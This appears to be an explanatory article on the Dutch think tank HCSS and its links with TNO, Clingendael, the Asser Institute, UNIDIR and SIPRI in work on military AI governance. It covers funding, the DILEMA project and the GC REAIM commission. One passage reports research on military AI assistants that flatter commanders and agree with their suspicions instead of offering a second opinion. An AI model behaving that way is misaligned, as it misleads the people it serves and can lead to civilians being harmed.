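# The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and its ties with Clingendael, TNO, the Asser Institute, UNIDIR and SIPRI on military AI

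## How HCSS grew out of TNO and Clingendael, and what still connects them

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) is a Dutch think tank that studies defence, security and geopolitics, mostly on contract for governments. It matters in the debate on military AI (any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics to weapons) chiefly because it ran the secretariat of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched that commission of experts in 2023, and it ended in September 2025. TNO, Clingendael, the Asser Institute, UNIDIR and SIPRI also work on military AI. Their ties with HCSS vary widely, and only TNO and Clingendael helped to create it.

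TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, is by far the largest of these organisations and the one that does the engineering work on military AI. It is a public body with a task set by law. Its revenue in 2019 was about €535 million, from the state and from contract research, according to its *Financial Statements 2019*. Security Delta, a network of security organisations in The Hague, lists the Ministry of Defence, the police, the fire services and industry among TNO's customers.

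Clingendael, formally the Netherlands Institute of International Relations, is a think tank that also trains diplomats. Several smaller institutes merged to form it in 1983, according to its *History*. Its *Mission and organisation* describes it as an independent foundation, but its *Income 2024* lists only the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence as funders above €500,000. Clingendael treats AI mainly as a question of national security and European power.

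The Asser Institute is a centre for international and European law in The Hague, funded by public money and research grants. Its DILEMA project examines how to design law and ethics into military AI. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is an autonomous UN body in Geneva. Governments pay for most of its work through voluntary contributions, and its researchers brief diplomats on autonomy in weapons and on military AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, receives a yearly grant from the Swedish government and raises the rest of its funding project by project. Its researchers study autonomous weapons, the law that applies to them, and how AI affects nuclear risk.

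Much of this work informs talks between governments. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, cover military AI as a whole and are held outside the UN. Within the UN, diplomats in Geneva discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The General Assembly in New York separately took up military AI more broadly in December 2024, through its First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

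### The joint centre of 2003

Rob de Wijk, the founder of HCSS, became head of the defence concepts division at the Dutch Ministry of Defence in 1989. In an essay for the tenth anniversary of HCSS, he writes that while he was there, one institute would write about the future of European security and another would do the modelling for a restructuring of the armed forces. The results did not fit together, so planners often used neither. TNO was good at the modelling, and de Wijk, who had joined its defence research council in 1993, wanted to combine that skill with the policy analysis of an ordinary think tank in one institute. His example was the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation that grew up around the US Air Force.

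The first attempt was a partnership with Clingendael, where de Wijk had been on secondment since 1997. According to European Forum Alpbach's conference biography *Rob de Wijk*, TNO and Clingendael set up the Clingendael Centre for Strategic Studies (CCSS) in 2003 as a joint venture, with de Wijk as director. Both organisations lent it experts to win and carry out commercial contracts.

The CCSS collaboration went badly. *Samenwerking met Clingendael* (2008), a report by the foreign ministry's evaluation inspectorate, IOB, gives the fullest account of why. CCSS was not a legal person, and the title of director, used for outside presentation, had no formal basis. TNO handled the money, and Clingendael at first had too little information about it. As early as 2004 the foreign ministry, which subsidised Clingendael together with the Ministry of Defence, objected that the arrangement was not transparent.

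In 2005 the director of CCSS also became head of Clingendael's security and conflict programme, and could now order Clingendael's staff to work for the commercial centre. IOB found that in practice CCSS got priority, partly to the detriment of research that the Ministry of Defence expected in return for its subsidy. At the end of 2005 the partners had still not settled accounts for Clingendael's contribution in 2003 and 2004.

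The agreement ran until the end of August 2006. That summer the foreign ministry proposed to let it lapse. Clingendael had come to the same view and wrote to TNO in mid-June that it would not renew the agreement. A committee of the two ministries, TNO and Clingendael then looked for other forms of cooperation, and concluded in October that any future cooperation should be arranged project by project. De Wijk left Clingendael a few months later.

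IOB's evaluators thought the break was unavoidable. Their account draws on letters between Clingendael and the foreign ministry and on the ministry's internal memos, so it lacks TNO's and de Wijk's sides. De Wijk's essay leaves out Clingendael. He writes that he and TNO's board decided to create a new institute, put The Hague in its name because the city wanted to add security to its profile of peace and justice, and rented offices in the city centre. The European RAND never came about, which he blames on frequent changes in TNO's board.

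Stephan De Spiegeleire, principal scientist at HCSS, gives Clingendael more credit in another anniversary essay for HCSS. He traces the original team to TNO for operations research, RAND for policy analysis and Clingendael for strategic analysis. On that evidence, HCSS is more the commercial half of a failed partnership than a spin-off of TNO. That half changed its name but kept its director and much of its method.

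HCSS counts its age from 2007, when it became much more independent of Clingendael than of TNO. J.W. Kelder, a retired vice-admiral who joined TNO's board in January 2009, was also a supervisory director of HCSS, according to a list of TNO board members' outside posts.

TNO companies are usually said to have held 80 per cent of HCSS's shares for years, and HCSS's managers to have owned the whole firm from December 2019. TNO's accounts are consistent with this but don't prove it. HCSS is not on TNO's list of holdings at the end of 2019, which rules out a direct stake at that date. TNO could still have held an indirect stake through First Dutch Innovations, which had bought into TNO's portfolio of companies. TNO owned 45 per cent of that firm, and the list does not include the firm's own holdings. Neither TNO nor HCSS has confirmed the 80 per cent figure or the date of the buyout.

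### TNO as a client

TNO, which helped to found HCSS, went on paying it for work, whatever happened to the shares. HCSS's *Client Overview 2022*, *Client Overview 2023* and *Client Overview 2025* all list TNO Defence, Safety and Security, TNO's military and security unit, in the €100,000 to €500,000 band. Only the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, joined by the national police in 2025, were in a higher band. That makes TNO one of HCSS's half-dozen or so largest clients.

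HCSS doesn't state what any of these payments were for, so they are good evidence of a steady commercial relationship but no evidence of joint work on AI. The joint studies with known subjects are on other topics. HCSS's *Rapport* (2014) presents one with TNO on the state of Dutch innovation, and HCSS also worked with TNO on a study for the government's defence industry strategy. TNO also pays Clingendael, but much less, between €10,000 and €50,000 in 2024.

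SIPRI appears once in the three overviews, in 2025, for less than €10,000. Clingendael, UNIDIR and the Asser Institute do not appear. HCSS and Clingendael share a research contract worth millions, but HCSS presumably books that income under the ministries that provide it.

### PROGRESS

The shared contract is PROGRESS, a framework begun in 2017 under which the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence commission research on foreign and security policy. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Request for Information (RFI) Progress 2.0* (2019), a notice to possible bidders for the second round, puts the cost of the first at about €1.6 million a year, half from each ministry. After a European tender, most of the first round's work went to a consortium of Clingendael and HCSS, while Clingendael ran some parts without HCSS, working with institutes abroad. An undated Clingendael notice about four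 such framework agreements lists SIPRI, Chatham House and others as its foreign partners.

The ministries wanted something specific for their money. PROGRESS research had to be relevant to policy and was explicitly not academic research, and officials were to work closely with the researchers in framing the questions. The foreign ministry also expected that very few organisations could qualify. Five themes divide the programme into work packages, which in Clingendael's *Progress* are:

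- geopolitics and global governance
- Europe and its strategic environment
- the European context
- security and defence
- strategic foresight

For the second round, from 2020 to 2023, the ministries replaced several contracts with one. The defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, described its terms in written answers to a member of the lower house, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Futselaar (SP) aan de Ministers van Defensie* (2023). Each ministry spent €1 million a year including VAT, and about 60 per cent went to Clingendael and 40 per cent to HCSS. The MP had asked whether HCSS had a framework contract for €800,000 a year. Ollongren said no, explaining that the contract was between the foreign ministry and Clingendael, with HCSS and the defence ministry as parties to the arrangement. HCSS's share of the combined €2 million was nonetheless about €800,000 a year.

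In reply to another MP, Ollongren supplied a list of PROGRESS studies since 2020, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2023). None of the roughly 80 titles, on subjects from Turkey and the Arctic to raw materials, mentions AI. The closest to military AI is a 2022 foresight study of "emerging/disruptive technologies", and a few others are on arms control. Titles are only a rough guide, since a study of disruptive technologies would very likely cover AI. The list also doesn't show which institute did each study, so it can't be used to tell how much Clingendael and HCSS researchers wrote together.

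By late 2025 AI was at least on the agenda. In *Kruispunt Europa*, Jasper, Neumann and Bax (2025) describe the programme's annual conference on 13 November, which the two institutes organised with the ministries. One of its four working sessions covered working with AI models and the implications, and its speakers included Tim Sweijs, research director of HCSS, and Bob Deen of Clingendael. Another dealt with Europe's dependence on American technology, including AI services. Sweijs and Deen closed the day with a preview of PROGRESS in 2026. The two institutes clearly know each other's work, hold events together and share two funders, but judging by the titles, this has not led to a joint study of military AI.

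### Different questions about AI

Clingendael and HCSS have mostly worked separately on AI. Clingendael's largest recent AI project is a set of scenarios for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the Authority for Digital Infrastructure. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) bases them on two uncertainties: how much access the Netherlands and the EU will have to advanced AI, and how deeply the technology will spread into daily life.

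In the first scenario, open models reach everyone, including terrorists who use them for partly autonomous attacks. In the next, AI agents, systems that pursue goals without step-by-step commands, upset labour markets and sharpen rivalry between states. In the last, Europe depends entirely on American or Chinese systems. The advice covers secure updates, computing power, protection of the information environment and, closest to the military, control of autonomous systems with both civilian and military uses. Defence is one of several sectors discussed. The scenarios are extrapolated from narrower systems and leave out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable and adaptable as people across most tasks.

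In *ReArm Europe*, a shorter Clingendael paper about armed forces, Stijnman (2025) criticises the EU's March 2025 defence white paper for lacking a workable short-term strategy on military AI. Erik Stijnman is a serving lieutenant colonel in the Dutch army, seconded to Clingendael. He distinguishes two ways AI can be disruptive. It can be a disruptive technology that creates something new, as when a language model drafts battle plans for a commander. It can also have a disruptive effect by linking existing equipment, such as drones, artillery and air defence, so that it works together better although no single part has changed much.

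Stijnman's case for the second use rests on timing. The head of Dutch military intelligence has said that Russia could be ready for a conflict with NATO before 2030, and much of the equipment that Europe is now ordering will enter service after that. Stijnman therefore argues that Europe should use AI to connect the weapons it already has, with Ukraine as the model. Ukrainian forces once needed 12 to 48 hours to find and engage a new target and now need 3 to 15 minutes. Stijnman credits this to small AI models together with a cloud-based command network, DELTA, but offers no way to tell how much the AI contributed. If most of the gain came from the network, Europe first needs shared data and common standards. Stijnman partly concedes this by asking the European Defence Agency to coordinate work on both.

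HCSS has concentrated on the rules for such systems. It ran GC REAIM's secretariat, and its website lists its publications on AI in the military domain under geopolitics and governance, although there are separate headings for defence and for emerging technologies. Its earlier interest was in defence planning. In 2017 De Spiegeleire announced a study on how AI might help defence organisations draw on people and resources outside government. From 2019 to 2021 the Dutch army paid HCSS €400,000 to run a knowledge platform on the context of unmanned systems, the contract on Ollongren's list that comes nearest to military AI. In September 2019 HCSS published an item on the ethics of robotic and autonomous systems in a military context. Since the item and the contract overlap in date and subject, the army's money may well have helped to turn HCSS towards questions of responsible use, but Ollongren's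 list does not include the contract's products.

TNO designs and tests systems for the armed forces, and its researchers have long studied how soldiers and autonomous machines can divide tasks so that people keep meaningful control. It also took part in the Asser Institute's DILEMA project. If a commission recommends that a commander must be able to understand and override a system, TNO can test whether a tired operator with four screens can do it. Neither think tank can run such experiments. Combining the two halves of de Wijk's European RAND would suit military AI rather well, but HCSS and TNO have kept them separate.

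### Who pays, and whether it matters

On 27 May 2023 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* asked in the headline of an article on HCSS whether the think tank with such a clear view of the world was also transparent about itself. Members of parliament from the left-wing SP and the radical-right FvD followed with questions of their own. The SP went furthest, asking whether HCSS accepted so many assignments from parts of the armed forces because it needed the work to keep going, and whether the navy and the coastguard had hired it to move issues to the top of the political agenda.

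Ollongren denied both. She replied that Defence commissions research because it needs knowledge, and that HCSS carries it out independently. A client's assurance that its contractor is independent is weak evidence, however, and the sums were substantial. Her list of research contracts outside PROGRESS has 17 entries from various parts of the defence organisation, totalling roughly €2.7 million for work between 2019 and 2024. In June 2023 one defence employee was on secondment at HCSS.

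De Spiegeleire, of HCSS, had himself described the pressure that worried the critics. He wrote with some pride that the institute had lasted a decade without institutional government support, "just fighting for one contract after another". An institute that depends on contracts has a reason to keep its clients happy, but the MPs did not identify a study whose conclusions a client had changed.

Clingendael's history suggests that a subsidy only eases the problem. The institute received a basic grant of more than €2.5 million a year in 2005–2008, but IOB still found that having to earn the rest of its fixed costs crowded out long-term research. At both institutes, commissioning most visibly affects which questions are studied.

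HCSS (2023) responded on the day the article appeared. It accused the newspaper of untruths and insinuations, said that it published more than 95 per cent of its research and always named the client, and promised to publish a list of clients every year from then on. It has done so for at least 2022, 2023 and 2025. The latest list includes clients below €10,000, which HCSS's own rule does not require.

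The lists are an improvement, but they leave a good deal unclear. They give bands instead of amounts, and the top band in 2025 runs from €500,000 to €2 million, so the two ministries together may have paid anything from €1 million to €4 million. Without a figure for the institute's total income, outsiders cannot work out how much it depends on them. HCSS also reserves the right to leave out funders for reasons of national security or company confidentiality. The lists don't link payments to projects either, which is awkward for military AI because the Dutch government launched GC REAIM and its ministries are HCSS's largest clients. The lists don't show what the secretariat cost or which ministry paid for it.

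## The Asser Institute's DILEMA project and HCSS's part in it

The Asser Institute and HCSS have been partners in research on military AI since 2020, though the institute is not an HCSS client. In September of that year Bérénice Boutin, a senior researcher in international law at the institute, started the project Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence, or DILEMA. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded it under a programme on responsible innovation. The project ran until 31 December 2024, according to the Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, and its researchers were still publishing results in 2026.

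### Support without replacement

DILEMA's main question is how to make sure that military AI supports the judgement and decisions of soldiers but never replaces them. An army could hand a decision to a machine on purpose, but software that only gives advice can have the same effect if the person receiving it has neither the time nor the information to disagree. At the launch, the Asser Institute said the project would study the "subtle ways in which AI can affect or reduce human agency", meaning people's capacity to decide and act for themselves. It split the main question into three:

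- why people must stay involved in certain functions and activities
- where their role matters most, above all for obeying the law and holding someone to account
- how to design and deploy the technology so that it fits legal and ethical rules

Where people are needed in the process depends on why they are involved. If the reason is that a court can punish a person but not a program, a signature at the end might be enough. If the reason is that telling a fighter from a civilian takes judgement, someone has to examine the evidence while the outcome can still be changed, and the designers have to show that person more than a score.

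The technical work included a working paper on modelling proportionality in software, according to headlines on the Asser Institute's project website. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is hard to build into a machine because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

### Partners and staff

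Boutin began with a small team that included Taylor Woodcock and Klaudia Klonowska, who both wrote their doctoral theses as part of the project. Terry Gill and Tom van Engers of the University of Amsterdam supervised it. Specialists in philosophy, computer science and military law joined later.

The partners at the launch included HCSS, TNO, the Dutch Ministry of Defence, NATO's Office of Legal Affairs, the defence company Thales Nederland and the peace organisation PAX. The Asser Institute's later *Project Partners* lists HCSS and the Geneva Graduate Institute as "consortium partners", and the ministry and NATO's lawyers among the "other partners". TNO, Thales and PAX are no longer listed. TNO kept a link through van Engers, whom the institute's *Project Team* describes as a lead scientist at TNO and a professor in Amsterdam.

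HCSS thus had the higher formal status, but TNO, unlike HCSS, had a scientist on the research team. The institute does not explain what a consortium partner had to contribute. Of the 65 news headlines on the project's website, only one refers to HCSS, and it is about a lecture. HCSS may well have given advice or attended closed meetings, as project partners often do, but beyond the listing and the lecture there is little evidence of what it did for DILEMA.

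SIPRI was closer to the project by this measure, although it was not a partner. Marta Bo, an associate researcher on DILEMA, worked for both the Asser Institute and SIPRI, and the two institutes run a joint short course on international law and military AI.

### The lecture and the norms paper

Tim Sweijs of HCSS gave the lecture "Military AI and International Norms Development: Quo Vadis?" at the Asser Institute on 21 May 2024. HCSS (2024) announced Boutin as moderator of the discussion. By then Sweijs was also scientific adviser to the secretariat of the Global Commission (GC REAIM). The lecture was to assess existing international initiatives in seven areas and sketch an agenda for further work.

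Four months later, HCSS and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky 2024), which centres on the same seven areas. DILEMA's audience had evidently heard an early version. The paper is not a joint product with DILEMA, however. Sweijs and Romansky thank CIGI's reviewers and two assistants, but nobody at DILEMA. They make considerable use of its researchers' work, citing Boutin on the responsibility of states, Magdalena Pacholska on mistakes of fact, and Jonathan Kwik and van Engers on opaque systems.

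Sweijs and Sofia Romansky use "norm" to mean a shared expectation about how states should behave. It is not legally binding, though states may later write it into law. A norm works only if states are willing to adopt it, others can verify that they comply, and there is some way to enforce it. Military AI makes these conditions hard to meet because the technology has many uses, civilian companies develop much of it, and the software can spread by download. States also fear giving up an advantage to rivals, and AI develops faster than governments can agree on policy.

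The paper compares 13 international documents. Seven are about military AI, including the call to action from the first REAIM summit, an American political declaration and NATO's AI strategy. Sweijs and Romansky used a topic's share of the words in each document and the detail of the wording to estimate how much attention it received. The method is rough, as they acknowledge, because a long passage on responsibility can still be vague. The gaps they found by reading the texts closely are more useful than the attention scores.

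| Focus area | What the initiatives leave open | Prospects, according to Sweijs and Romansky |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance with international law | Which treaties and principles apply to which uses | Easy to adopt, hard to verify or enforce |
| Responsibility and accountability | Where one party's responsibility ends and another's begins | Fairly easy to adopt, hard to verify or enforce |
| Explainability and traceability | How much of either each type of system needs | Moderately easy to adopt, feasible to verify, complicated to enforce |
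| Bias and harm mitigation | What counts as harm, and how to prevent it | Fairly easy to adopt, and verifiable once the gaps are filled |
| Reliability | How reliable each type of system must be, and under what conditions | Fairly easy to adopt |
| Governability (being able to take over a system or switch it off) | Who has to step in | Hard to adopt and enforce, easier to verify |
| Exchange of practices | Who should share what, when states and companies compete | Underdeveloped |

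States most readily commit to obeying international law, but that commitment is among the hardest to check. Sweijs and Romansky therefore want negotiators to move from general principles to technical and operational detail. They also want norms to cover every stage from production to use in battle.

One objection is that existing law is enough, and that searching for new norms distracts from applying it. Sweijs and Romansky reply that norms would build on the law by spelling out how it applies. A harder problem is that states that agree on vague wording may no longer agree once it is made specific. Sweijs and Romansky accept that rivalry pushes states towards the weakest terms all will accept, but argue that laying foundations first has historically made later agreement easier. Much of their optimism depends on that claim, which they do not test against past negotiations.

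### A system that recommends targets

Decision-support systems illustrate the difference between the two institutes. Such a system might search drone footage and intercepted calls and give a commander a list of suspected enemy positions, each of which the commander approves or rejects. It is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on every strike. Four of the seven military documents in the HCSS paper are about autonomous weapons, so they largely do not cover such systems. DILEMA's researchers had pointed to this problem in February 2023, when the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* called for international debates to cover the full range of military AI, and decision-support systems in particular.

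DILEMA's lawyers would start with the commander's agency. According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klonowska and Woodcock dispute the comparison behind a common defence of targeting software, that it is faster and more accurate than people and therefore helps armies obey the law. In practice the human and the machine work together, and the software changes how targeting is done. A commander who uses the system might look less closely at each target or approve many more of them, so a good accuracy score in testing does not settle whether the commander will meet the legal duties of an attacker.

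Users can also influence the AI's answers. Kwik has studied military assistants that flatter their users. Such an assistant could agree with a commander who already suspects a building instead of offering a second opinion. Kwik recommends better design and training to counter this.

The HCSS paper quotes Kwik and van Engers's view that armed forces should maximise performance only as far as the law allows. An opaque model may be the wrong choice, even when it finds more targets than a simpler one, if nobody can tell when it is likely to make errors.

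If the strike kills civilians unlawfully, the lawyers ask who is responsible. Boutin's 2023 article *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* covers the state's responsibility for wrongful use and for failing to ensure, when developing or buying a system, that it complied with the law. The lawyers would then examine the procurement office's decisions as well as the commander's.

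HCSS's analysts, Sweijs and Romansky, start with how governments could check each other's compliance if they agreed that a person must properly review every recommended target. They point out that AI may leave no visible trace on a military system, and that its owner can switch it off or update the software after an inspection. They cite Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza, which raised questions about how far AI determined the choice of targets and how the operators had been trained. A rival that cannot answer such questions has little reason to trust the promise or make the same one. Sweijs and Romansky discuss remedies including audits of code and training, software that allows verification without exposing secrets, and confidence-building measures (voluntary steps such as exchanging information).

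The DILEMA researchers and HCSS agree that responsibility should not fall on the commander alone. Sweijs and Romansky, citing Boutin, want it divided clearly among everyone involved in a system's life, from designers to states. The two groups' proposals differ in how much they depend on other countries. The Dutch armed forces could apply DILEMA's advice on their own, since their legal duties do not depend on what Russia or China does. HCSS's norms achieve much less if the main military powers stay out. The norms also need DILEMA's legal work, because a rule requiring "proper" review means little until someone defines "proper".

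### ELSA Lab Defence and the rules of engagement

HCSS, TNO and the Asser Institute also belong to a second project, ELSA (ethical, legal and societal aspects) Lab Defence. TNO leads the lab and the other two are partners, according to the Asser Institute's *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* (2022). The Ministry of Defence, the Netherlands Defence Academy and several universities also take part. The lab won its funding in a national research competition that awarded more than €10.9 million to five projects. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* lists the lab's duration as 2022 to 2027.

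The lab is developing a method for judging when a military use of AI is acceptable, and its members want it to eventually become an independent advisory office. They worry about too little use of AI as well as too much, since fear or ignorance could keep the armed forces from adopting something useful. HCSS's *ELSA Lab Defence* lists Sweijs as the participant from HCSS, Boutin from the Asser Institute and three people from TNO. It assigns law to Leiden and the Asser Institute, ethics to Delft, and technology to TNO and the Defence Academy, but gives HCSS no specialism. The lab also plans to follow technological and military developments around the world, a task that would suit HCSS. Of the known projects, this one comes closest to combining TNO's engineering with HCSS's policy analysis on military AI.

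DILEMA and ELSA Lab Defence held a joint workshop at the Asser Institute on 6 and 7 November 2024. Kwik, who works on the lab for the institute, led it with colleagues. The workshop covered rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how armed forces may use force. Legal, military and technical experts discussed whether the traditional numbered rules could include instructions about AI, and how the officials who write the rules could turn technical limits into clear orders. The experts also tried drafting such instructions for a fictional case.

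The Asser Institute's 32-page policy brief, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence*, followed in February 2025. The institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* gives two main findings, that instructions for AI have to fit the context in which a force uses it, and that effective control requires thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators. The experts wanted to keep the existing rules of engagement but thought that AI would probably need more flexible directives alongside them.

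A directive might allow the targeting system to be used against armoured vehicles in open country but forbid its use in a city, where its training data are poor. That is much more specific than anything in the 13 international documents, and an army could adopt it without a treaty. But the findings come from experts discussing an invented case, so they do not show that operators under pressure would follow such a directive.

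### The 2026 book

DILEMA's final results are in *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*, an open-access book of 13 chapters edited by Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh (2026). Overall, the book concludes that military AI needs new forms of governance, technical design informed by ethics, firm arrangements for legal compliance and accountability, and clearly stated limits on its use. Few people in the field would object to any of these points, but the individual chapters are more specific.

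One of them, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026), deals with failures that nobody could have foreseen, which the law of armed conflict is usually expected to tolerate as accidents. The chapter argues that an army can often prevent the same accident from happening again if it reports each failure, analyses it and changes how it uses the system. If a targeting system once mistook a water lorry for a rocket launcher, the next commander should know. This is sensible, but it relies on armed forces to record their own errors during a war. Getting them to share those errors with other states, as the norm on exchanging practices would require, will be harder.

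Klonowska argues in the thesis *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026) that armed forces introduce AI slowly and by experiment, and that constantly retraining and adjusting models also shapes legal norms. Some of the norms that matter for a targeting system would then come from the officers and engineers who adjust it. Sweijs and Romansky allow for this in principle, since they recognise that technical standards can also create norms, but comparing published declarations cannot detect it. Researchers would need access to the military units and companies doing the work, which TNO is better placed to get than HCSS or the Asser Institute.

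## The Global Commission: how HCSS worked with experts from UNIDIR and SIPRI

HCSS worked most closely with UNIDIR and SIPRI on military AI in GC REAIM, where three researchers from the two institutes served as advisers. The Dutch government launched the commission at the first REAIM summit in February 2023, for an initial two years, and HCSS ran its secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. The commission's members were to connect the many groups working on rules for military AI and to write advice for governments, armed forces and industry.

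### Secretariat, commissioners and experts

Three HCSS employees made up the secretariat. Michel Rademaker headed it, Tim Sweijs was its scientific adviser, and Sofia Romansky coordinated the project and acted as "penholder", the person who writes up a group's text. The commission consisted of 17 commissioners and a chair, Byung-se Yun, a former foreign minister of South Korea. A separate advisory group had 31 experts, including the three from UNIDIR and SIPRI.

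Only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the views and recommendations in GC REAIM's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025). The experts advised them and wrote policy notes, but neither the experts nor their employers had to agree with the report, so it doesn't commit UNIDIR or SIPRI to anything. GC REAIM thanks organisations such as the Brookings Institution and the University of Edinburgh's law school for supporting its meetings, but neither UNIDIR nor SIPRI is among them.

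The commission met five times. Three of the meetings coincided with summits, so the members were in the same city as many of the officials they hoped to advise.

| Date | Place | Occasion or host |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July 2024 | Washington | NATO summit |
| 11 September 2024 | Seoul | Second REAIM summit |
| 11–15 November 2024 | Cape Town or nearby Stellenbosch (HCSS gives both) | None stated |
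| 6–8 May 2025 | Abu Dhabi | Trends Research & Advisory, a think tank |
| 24–26 June 2025 | The Hague | NATO summit |

Between meetings, eight commissioners led working groups on parts of the subject and five formed a drafting committee. Three of the experts, none from UNIDIR or SIPRI, gave sustained help with the text. Outsiders could comment on drafts in February and March 2025 and again in July and August. Netta Goussac of SIPRI did so, as did the Red Cross and ministries from six countries.

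The Dutch foreign and defence ministries were among those who commented on the report, and their ministers wrote a foreword. The commissioners describe their judgement as independent. But the acknowledgements list only the commenters' names, so readers can't tell whether the government, which set up the commission, changed anything in the report.

### Who came from where

HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* gives the affiliations of most members. It lists Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, and Yasmin Afina, a researcher in that programme, under UNIDIR. It also lists Afina under the University of Essex, and Vincent Boulanin under SIPRI. The commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, a brigadier general from Singapore's defence ministry, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. No member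 has a Russian affiliation, which is a serious gap for a body that hoped to shape global norms.

The map lists nobody from Clingendael, TNO or the Asser Institute. A member could still have held a post at one of them, because the map gives only one affiliation for most members and none for Kenneth Payne, Saeedeh Babaii and Li Qiang. The Dutch institutions on the map are the Netherlands Defence Academy, Utrecht University and Delft University of Technology, whose Jeroen van den Hoven was a commissioner.

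The missing institutes still had links to the commission. Delft and the Defence Academy work with HCSS, TNO and the Asser Institute in ELSA Lab Defence. The commissioners also cite two DILEMA researchers, Taylor Woodcock on human agency and Marta Bo on bias in military AI.

### The policy notes

The advisory group's series has 19 notes, according to HCSS, which published them in the spring of 2025. Researchers from UNIDIR and SIPRI wrote three of them. HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications* states that the British foreign ministry paid for the series and that the authors chose their own topics. The notes do not represent the view of the commission as a whole.

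Boulanin's note is about generative AI in weapon systems. Generative AI models produce new text, images or other content from patterns in their training data. According to HCSS's summary, Boulanin warns of accidental harm, misuse and the erosion of human control, and says armed forces should adopt such models cautiously, with technical, organisational and policy safeguards.

According to the final report, one reason for caution is that models of this kind have no internal representation of truth, so they can produce plausible falsehoods or agree with a user who is wrong. In a weapon system, this fault could turn a vague sensor reading into a confident description of an enemy vehicle. Deciding how much testing is enough is harder than calling for caution, particularly for a ministry that believes its rivals won't wait.

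Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, look for progress that doesn't depend on a new treaty, which they consider difficult to negotiate in the current political climate. They also argue that armed forces need help turning existing law into daily practice. By "tactical governance" they mean the rules and procedures within a country's defence organisation that shape a technology from the first idea to its disposal. The term has nothing to do with battlefield tactics. They discuss eight groups of tools:

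- national strategies and ethical principles
- prizes and research funding
- procurement
- military doctrine
- operating procedures, logbooks and reviews after missions
- rules of engagement
- training
- controls on retiring, selling or giving away old systems

Suppose an army wants software to recognise targets in drone footage. Its ministry can require bidders to test for bias and for resistance to enemy tampering, and refuse to buy a product that fails. Doctrine defines what the software is for, and operating procedures set out who may switch it on, what to check beforehand and how to override it. Rules of engagement can require a person to confirm every target, or confine an autonomous system to a given area and period. Logs let investigators reconstruct a suspected violation of the law. Training has to keep operators from trusting the software too much or never trusting it at all.

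The same tools can also loosen human control. Persi Paoli and Afina give the example of a drone swarm attacking a warship, where a higher authority might allow the defences to fire without a person confirming each target. Their proposal is thus about who may make such an exception and under what rules, and does not guarantee that a person will approve every shot.

The part on old systems is the most original. A government might sell or donate outdated AI to a less advanced army, where it could fail, or an adversary could obtain it and take it apart. Software that learns may also carry over biases from its first deployment. Persi Paoli and Afina want governments to vet, retest and retrain such systems before transferring them. Arms exporters already give away old vehicles, so the problem is likely to arise with software.

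The great advantage of tactical governance is that a ministry can start without its rivals' consent, but it can also quietly relax its own rules. Persi Paoli and Afina acknowledge that these tools vary in strength between countries, and that countries harmonise them only as far as this brings a military advantage, for instance within an alliance. They suggest that states publish unclassified summaries of secret doctrine. These would help allies and parliaments, but a rival would still have to take them on trust, the problem that Sweijs and Romansky stressed in their paper on norms.

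Persi Paoli and Afina are also more confident than the commissioners about accountability. They argue that the military system of delegated authority already prevents a gap in responsibility, so a special rule on AI would only clarify matters. The commissioners agree that the chain of command remains in place, but worry that the speed and complexity of AI could lead people to approve decisions without properly scrutinizing them. The commissioners' argument is stronger, because a chain of command establishes who must answer for an attack but doesn't ensure that this person had the time and knowledge to prevent a mistake.

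A second note by Afina and Persi Paoli, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, covers how to balance technical depth with practicality. An engineer told to "test the system thoroughly" has nothing to measure. A detailed threshold for one type of model may be useless for the next, and a small army may not have the staff to apply it. The commissioners cite this note when discussing what national strategies for military AI should contain.

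### What the commissioners recommended

The central idea of the final report is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start and maintain it until they retire the system. This applies to the organisation using the AI as well as to the software, so an army with a well-designed program but untrained operators would not meet the standard.

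Three guiding principles follow from this. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. Its designers must work and test systematically, so that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions stays with human operators. And institutions must give people the training and the tools they need to make informed decisions. GC REAIM turns the principles into five core recommendations:

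1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law, and spell out which uses are unlawful.
2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons stays under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, supported by training and rigorous testing.
4. Set up a permanent international dialogue that includes states, industry and civil society, with a yearly REAIM meeting as its starting point.
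5. Create a central network of experts to share knowledge and help states build up their own.

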